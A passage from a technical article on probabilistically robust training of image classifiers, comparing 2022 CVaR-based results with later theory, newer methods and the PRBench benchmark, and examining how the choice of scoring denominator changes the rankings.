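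With ρ₀ = 0.01, the construction uses eight inputs whose balls do not overlap and 256 models, one for each subset of the inputs. Each model is correct throughout these balls except in a tiny pocket near each input in its subset, and no pocket fills more than 0.125% of its ball. If a single harmful perturbation counts as a failure, each model fails on exactly the inputs in its subset, so the VC dimension, which Vidyasagar had used to calculate sample sizes in control, is at least 8. If 1% of perturbations may fail, the pockets no longer count as failures and the VC dimension is at most 1.

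The number of examples needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, so the worst-case learner needs about eight times as many. The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows slowly and is only about 21 when ρ₀ is one in a million. Robey and colleagues call the possible saving exponential. All 256 models are equally good at ρ₀, so a learner has nothing to find out.

The theorem shows that such classes exist, but not that neural networks are among them. In *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, Raman, Tewari and Subedi later found other classes for which a learner that must choose a model from the class cannot succeed even under the relaxed requirement.

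### Results on images

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and a standard network called ResNet-18. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from dark to bright, and random perturbations were drawn uniformly within these limits. Robey and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, training on random perturbations, tilted training and several kinds of adversarial training, including their own earlier method, DALE. The attack in the third column is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the attack-trained network in the fourth row learned from perturbations also found by PGD.

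| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Random perturbations | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| Tilted | 93.19% | 8.93% | 84.42% | 76.46% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

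The new method had the highest ProbAcc at both levels and lost about half a percentage point of ordinary accuracy, while adversarial training lost about ten. Robey and colleagues report an improvement of more than six points in ProbAcc(0.01) over every other method, but the table shows a lead of 6.2 points over PGD and only 5.65 over DALE.

Much of the lead comes from ordinary accuracy. An image that the network misclassifies without noise will rarely pass the ProbAcc test, so a network with 84% accuracy is unlikely to score above 84%. Dividing ProbAcc(0.01) by ordinary accuracy roughly estimates the share of correctly classified images that also resist noise. The result is 97.6% for PGD training, 94.4% for the new method and 83.9% for ordinary training. The network trained with the new method classifies more images correctly under noise, but the PGD-trained network is more stable on the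 images it classifies correctly without noise.

Robey and colleagues also say that their method's lead increases as ρ falls, which would make it most useful for strict requirements. This holds against ordinary training, where the lead grows from 5.1 points at ρ = 0.1 to 9.4 at ρ = 0.01, but not against PGD training, where it shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.2. The PGD-trained network loses less than one point between those two levels and theirs loses nearly three, so PGD training would probably do better at some much smaller ρ.

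The row for random perturbations is odd because this baseline trained on the same kind of noise that the test uses, yet it resists noise no better than ordinary training. Such training did help in later tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the 2022 comparison may overstate the new method's advantage over its simplest alternative.

ProbAcc is an estimate. In the experiments on handwritten digits, Robey and colleagues calculated it from 100 sampled perturbations per image. If 2% of an image's perturbations are harmful, there is a 40% chance that at most one of the 100 samples causes an error, in which case the image passes a 1% limit. Such mistakes matter less in an average over thousands of images than in a guarantee for one. Certifying that a single image meets the 1% limit with 99.9% confidence would take 688 correct answers in a row, according to the control engineers' formula from the 1990s.

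The advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ProbAcc(0.01) was 91.7% for the new method, 89.9% for training on random perturbations and 89.2% for DALE. Accuracy under attack was 3.1% for the new method and 52.0% for DALE. On MNIST digits, with a larger radius of 0.3, ProbAcc(0.01) was 98.5% for the new method and 98.3% for PGD training. The PGD-trained network's ordinary accuracy was 0.16 points lower than the new method's, but its accuracy under attack was 94.5%, compared with 26.0%.

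### When an attacker chooses the perturbation

On CIFAR-10, the probabilistically robust network classified 0.71% of images correctly under attack, slightly fewer than the ordinary network. At least 87.8% of the test images therefore passed the test of resisting 99% of random perturbations and still had a harmful one that a standard attack could find. (In a separate experiment, reducing ρ in training did improve accuracy under attack, at the cost of ordinary accuracy.)

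These two results are compatible because harmful perturbations can be very rare and still easy to find. Robey and colleagues use this rarity in arguing for their method. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume and low dimension, and argue that adversarial training gives up accuracy to protect these regions. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account, since almost all of the lost accuracy returns when training stops protecting them. But an attack follows the network's gradients instead of searching at random, so the small volume of these regions does not protect the network.

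Charnes and colleagues had stopped treating the weather as an opponent because it does not respond to a company's plans. Smoothed analysis has a similar justification, since nobody chooses the noise in the data. An attacker, however, can study the network before choosing a perturbation. The worst case then describes what will happen, while a chance constraint under uniform noise limits only the probability that a random perturbation causes an error.

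Many systems face no such opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *PRASS* that in some settings perturbations are more likely to arise by chance than through deliberate effort. A camera with a noisy sensor is an example. The noise in the 2022 experiments was uniform and independent from pixel to pixel, but a real sensor's noise may be neither.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network's gradients can defeat a limit of 1% by trying repeatedly. If 1% of perturbations of an image are harmful, 100 random attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a ρ of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the strictest level that Robey and colleagues tested.

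## 2022 to 2026: what later theory and benchmarks showed

The 2022 training objective depends only on an image's perturbed copies, so a network can satisfy the chance constraint even if it misclassifies the unaltered image. Bungert and colleagues identified this defect in *It begins with a boundary* (2023), a geometric study of probabilistically robust learning.

Suppose an input is a single number z, perturbations are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only within 0.004 of z. It is then wrong for 0.4% of perturbations, so with ρ = 0.01 its loss is zero, even though it misclassifies z itself. If a classifier did this around every input, and the inputs were far enough apart, it would have a ProbAcc(0.01) of 100% and an ordinary accuracy of zero.

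Bungert and colleagues' repair counts an input as a failure if the classifier is wrong about the input itself or about more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations:

loss at z = max{ 1[ h(z) ≠ y ], 1[ P( h(z + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ ] }

Here h(z) is the classifier's answer and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The average of this loss is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that fail the perturbation test. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, so their share acts as a kind of perimeter, which grows when the boundary is longer or runs through regions with more data.

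The repaired loss also has sensible limits. At ρ = 0 it requires resistance to all perturbations except a set with probability zero. At ρ = 1 no input can exceed the tolerance, so only the ordinary error remains. The original objective does not approach the ordinary error as ρ nears 1, because any classifier that gets a few perturbed copies right satisfies it. Robey and colleagues therefore defined the case ρ = 1 separately, as the average loss under noise.

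Bungert and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no test with other functions of p, the probability of an error under perturbation. One is the ramp min(p/ρ, 1), which equals the CVaR when every loss is 0 or 1. If p is below ρ, the worst fraction ρ of perturbations contains all the errors, so its average loss is p/ρ.

In the 2022 results, one network classified randomly perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones. It was trained on house numbers with a one-step attack called FGSM, and it classified 80.69% of unaltered test images correctly but 85.55% of their noisy copies. Even if it was right about every noisy copy of the images it had classified correctly, it must also have been right about at least a quarter of the noisy copies of the images it had misclassified. A network can therefore be wrong about an image and right about many of its noisy copies, though these figures don't show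 how many misclassified images would pass a 1% test.

### When a learner must choose from the class

Tolerating a few harmful perturbations can reduce the number of training examples needed, but not for every class of model that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Raman and colleagues proved that, for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no proper learner succeeds at a fixed ρ, however many examples it has. A proper learner must return a model from the class, while an improper learner may return any rule, such as a majority vote among several models.

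A variation on the 2022 construction shows how this can happen. It uses 200 inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Every model in the class is wrong on the same 1% of each ball. Each model is also wrong on a tiny region of its own in 100 of the balls, and the class contains one model for every possible choice of 100. With ρ = 0.01, the shared errors are just within the limit and any extra error exceeds it, so each model fails on exactly the 100 inputs whose balls contain its extra regions.

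Suppose the data come from only 100 of the inputs, so that one model in the class never fails on them. A learner that has seen 50 of these inputs can rule out every model that fails there, but it has no information about which 50 of the other 150 inputs also belong to the data. The model it chooses fails on 100 of those 150. On average, it therefore fails on about 33 of the 50 unseen inputs that belong to the data, or a third of the data. For any fixed number of examples, a large enough version of this construction makes the learner fail in the same way. An improper learner could return a rule with no pockets.

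The trouble comes from the jump in the loss at ρ, where a negligible increase in error probability counts as much as a total failure. Raman and colleagues proved that proper learning works for any class with a finite VC dimension if the loss changes at a limited rate with the error probability. The number of examples needed is then close to that for ordinary learning. The ramp min(p/ρ, 1) meets this condition because its slope never exceeds 1/ρ. CVaR therefore has a statistical advantage over the quantile, as well as being easier to optimise.

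A different ramp gives a guarantee about the original yes-or-no test. Suppose the loss is zero up to an error probability of 0.5%, then rises linearly to 1 at 1%. A model's average ramp loss is then at least its failure rate at ρ = 0.01 and at most its failure rate at ρ = 0.005. A learner that minimises the ramp loss therefore does about as well at 1% as the best model in the class does at 0.5%, but it needs more examples as the two levels move closer together.

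### Three newer training methods

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed three more ways to train for probabilistic robustness. (The three papers have different first authors, all named Zhang.)

*PRASS* (2024) keeps the 2022 approach but replaces CVaR with the entropic value at risk, or EVaR. For an input whose loss under random perturbation is L, this is

EVaR(L; 1 − ρ) = min over t > 0 of { t·ln E[ e^(L/t) ] + t·ln(1/ρ) }

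The EVaR formula is the Bernstein approximation from chance-constrained optimisation, applied to the loss on one input. Tilted training also averages the exponential of the loss, but it uses a fixed parameter t, whereas EVaR uses the t that gives the tightest bound. Every sampled perturbation contributes to EVaR, while CVaR excludes those with losses below its threshold.

EVaR is never below CVaR, so it is more conservative. For the earlier image with losses of 0.1 and 6, CVaR at ρ = 0.01 was 3.05, while EVaR is about 5.5, close to the maximum of 6 that adversarial training uses.

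AT-PR (2025) starts from adversarial training instead. For each image, it runs the PGD attack from several starting points to find different adversarial examples. From each example it then moves towards the nearest decision boundary to measure how far away the boundary is. The example with the greatest distance sits in the middle of the largest ball in which every image is misclassified, and the network trains on that one. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the method in *PRBench*, write its goal as

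min over θ of E[ max k, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ γ and every image within k of z + δ being misclassified ]

AT-PR targets the widest harmful region because removing it should reduce the share of harmful perturbations more than removing the single worst perturbation would. But width is an imperfect guide to volume, so AT-PR will target a wider, rounder region even when a long, thin one contains more harmful perturbations.

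*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, followed in September 2026. It uses two probability distributions over images. The first, p_dis, is normally distributed noise around the original image. The second, p_vic, favours images on which the network has a high loss, with a density proportional to e^(cL) for some c > 0. Adversarial examples are most likely where the two overlap, so the method tries to push them apart. It measures their separation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p_dis/p_vic) under p_dis. The central theorem is

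robustness ≥ 1 − [ ln Z − H − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ] / m

where Z is the constant that makes p_vic add up to 1, H is the entropy of p_dis, and m is the smallest value of cL on any misclassified image.

This bound is simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = −H − c·E[L] + ln Z

where the average is over random noise, so the expression in square brackets equals c·E[L]. The theorem is then Markov's inequality. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least m/c, so the probability of a misclassification is at most the average loss divided by m/c. With the standard cross-entropy loss, m/c is at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2 whenever another label ties with it or beats it. An average loss of 0.01 under noise therefore guarantees a robustness of at least 98.6%.

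The entropy H does not depend on the network, so maximising this bound by the paper's method is the same as minimising the average loss under random noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth had already proposed training on random noise for this purpose in 2021.

Unlike ordinary noise training, the practical algorithm uses Langevin dynamics to draw harmful perturbations. Langevin dynamics combines steps along the network's gradient with random movements. To correct for the preference for harmful perturbations, the algorithm gives each one a weight proportional to e^(−cL), where L is its loss. With c = 1, for example, two perturbations with losses of 1 and 4 receive weights of 95% and 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method's gradient approaches the gradient of their objective as the number of samples grows, so with enough samples the method becomes noise training. With only a few samples, most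 perturbations are still harmful, so the result is a compromise between noise training and adversarial training.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method gave higher probabilistic robustness than PGD training under random noise of scale 0.2 (80.62% against 77.03%), but lower accuracy under a PGD attack (32.53% against 45.80%).

### A benchmark for probabilistic robustness

Until late 2025, each of these training methods was evaluated with its own tests. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues released *PRBench*, which evaluates 13 training methods with the same tests. It covers 229 trained networks across ten architectures and seven image datasets, and samples 100 perturbations of each test image. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same perturbation radius of 8/255 as in 2022. AutoAttack is a strong combination of attacks. KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training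 that uses perturbations chosen to change the network's predicted probabilities as much as possible.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 160 |
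| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 27 |

Adversarial training had a higher ProbAcc than the noise and CVaR methods, although it was designed for a different purpose. AT-PR scored slightly higher than adversarial training. KL-PGD came within 0.1 points of AT-PR in about a sixth of the time, and was more accurate both on unaltered images and under attack. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on most of the other datasets. They suggest, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness. PRBench groups EVaR with CVaR and reports no separate results for it, so these figures do not test the entropic method.

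The CVaR network also shows that testing with only one attack can overstate a network's resistance. It classified 41.79% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack and 33.45% under a twenty-step one, but none under AutoAttack or C&W, another strong attack.

Noise and CVaR training also generalised better to new images than PGD training. The average share of perturbations classified correctly was 3.9 points lower on test images than on training images for CVaR, 4.8 points lower for uniform noise and 11.4 points lower for PGD. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about how smoothly each objective changes with the network's parameters. They state that the CVaR objective is smooth whenever the loss is, whereas the maximum used in adversarial training is not.

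That statement about CVaR is not true in general. Suppose the loss is 1 + θδ, where δ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and θ is a single parameter in the same range. This loss is smooth in θ, but its average over the worst share ρ of perturbations is 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|, which has a corner at θ = 0. The maximum, 1 + |θ|, has almost the same corner when ρ is small. This theorem therefore does not explain the measured gap, although the gap is real.

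### Why the two sets of results seem to disagree

In 2022, the CVaR method beat PGD training on ProbAcc(0.01), by 88.55% to 82.32%, but in PRBench it lost by 92.56% to 98.01%. Most of this reversal arises because Robey and colleagues calculated ProbAcc over all test images, while PRBench includes only those that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation.

Multiplying a PRBench score by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that also pass the perturbation test. This share is 0.9801 × 83.83% = 82.2% for PGD training and 0.9256 × 89.91% = 83.2% for CVaR. It is the success rate under Bungert and colleagues' repaired criterion. It can be slightly lower than the 2022 measure, which also counts any misclassified images whose perturbed copies pass.

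Dividing the 2022 scores by ordinary accuracy converts them the other way and gives about 97.6% for PGD training and 94.4% for CVaR. This assumes that no misclassified image passes the test, but the ranking is fairly safe even if some do. Even if none of CVaR's misclassified images passed, PGD training would fall behind only if at least 17% of its own did.

| Training | 2022, all images | 2022, correctly classified images (estimate) | PRBench, correctly classified images | PRBench, all images |
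|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 83.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.3% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

In both studies, PGD training ranks first when scores include only correctly classified images, but below CVaR when they include all images. Its scores are close between the two studies under either scoring method.

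The results in the other rows differ more. Over all images, noise training scored ten points higher in PRBench than in the 2022 paper, while CVaR scored five points lower and fell from first place to third. The change of denominator cannot explain these differences. The two CVaR networks were evidently different, since the 2022 network classified 0.71% of images correctly under a PGD attack and the PRBench network more than 40%. Robey and colleagues tuned ρ by cross-validation, whereas PRBench's settings for CVaR specify 20 perturbations per image but no value of ρ. PRBench therefore weakens the 2022 claim that CVaR training is better than adding noise.

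### Was the 2022 evaluation wrong?

Zhang and colleagues describe the difference in scoring as a possible inconsistency in the 2022 code, which they say they corrected. They argue that a network should get no credit for being "robustly wrong", or keeping the same wrong answer when the image changes. Robey and colleagues' published formula gives no credit for this, because it compares each answer with the correct label. Their definition refers to the proportion of instances that pass and does not exclude misclassified instances, so the code was consistent with the formula in including them.

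Zhang and colleagues support their correction by quoting another paper's rule that for a wrongly classified image "the robustness should be 0". But that rule keeps misclassified images in the denominator as failures instead of leaving them out of the average, which gives the last column of the table above. PRBench itself uses all test images when it measures accuracy under attack.

Leaving out misclassified images can make a worse network look better. Suppose network A classifies 50 of 100 images correctly and resists noise on all 50. Network B classifies the same 50 and 40 more correctly, and resists noise on 85 of its 90. If only correctly classified images count, A scores 100% and B scores 94%, although B is reliable on 35 more images. The PRBench score measures only the errors that noise adds to those a network already makes. Anyone choosing between networks for a noisy camera needs to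 know the share of all images that each one classifies correctly despite noise.

The choice of denominator matters on nearly every dataset in PRBench. Each cell of the next table gives ProbAcc(0.01) first over correctly classified images, then over all images. The model is ResNet-18 on every dataset except the MNIST digits, where it is a small four-layer network.

| Dataset | PGD | CVaR | Uniform noise |
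|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% / 82.2% | 92.6% / 83.2% | 94.9% / 89.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% / 55.9% | 84.2% / 60.7% | 86.3% / 64.6% |
| CINIC-10 | 98.1% / 67.0% | 87.6% / 69.0% | 92.3% / 78.8% |
| SVHN | 97.7% / 88.1% | 96.6% / 91.7% | 97.2% / 93.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 97.5% / 48.9% | 87.6% / 54.9% | 89.0% / 58.3% |
| ImageNet-50 | 99.4% / 62.9% | 95.1% / 73.3% | 96.7% / 76.8% |
| MNIST | 99.2% / 98.3% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 98.5% / 97.8% |

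Among correctly classified images, PGD training has the highest pass rate on every dataset, though it leads CVaR by only a few hundredths of a point on MNIST. Among all images, noise training beats PGD training by 5 to 14 points on the first six datasets, and it also beats CVaR on each of them. On CIFAR-10, noise training takes a tenth of PGD's training time and a twentieth of CVaR's. The result is similar for ViT-Large, a much larger network pretrained on other images. On CIFAR-10, 96.0% of all images pass after noise training, 94.9% after ordinary training and 86.5% after PGD training.

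These figures support only part of the hypothesis that adversarial training makes special methods unnecessary. CVaR looks hard to justify, since noise training performs better and needs less computation on six of the seven datasets. But when nobody is attacking the network, adversarial training is a poor substitute for noise training, because it loses more in ordinary accuracy than it gains in stability. The noise-trained networks, however, offer almost no protection against attacks.

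### Other kinds of noise

All the scores above use uniform noise within the training radius. PRBench also tests networks with normally distributed noise and with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The choice of noise hardly matters on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. In every test, the networks trained with PGD or with any of the three kinds of noise are right for 98.7% to 99.6% of perturbations of correctly classified images.

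The networks differ more when the radius is almost four times as large, at 0.12. The table gives the average share of perturbations that each network classifies correctly at this radius, again for correctly classified images only.

| Training | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| Uniform noise | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Normal noise | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
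| Laplace noise | 84.4% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Here adversarial training with PGD still has an advantage under normal and Laplace noise when misclassified images are included in the denominator and counted as failures. The PGD-trained network scores about 77% under both, compared with about 66% and 65% for the network trained on normal noise. Under uniform noise, both networks score about 80%. PGD training therefore gives some protection against noise much stronger than the designer expected, while noise training gives better results when the designer has judged the noise's strength correctly.

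Training on normal noise also works better than training on uniform noise in all three columns, including the one that tests on uniform noise. The best training distribution is therefore not always the test distribution.

Adversarial training's advantage under strong noise did not hold on MNIST. Training used a radius of 0.3. At a test radius of 0.45, the PGD-trained network was correct on 87.7% of Laplace perturbations, compared with 99.5% for the network trained on Laplace noise. Both networks classified more than 99% of unaltered digits correctly, so the denominator barely affects this comparison.
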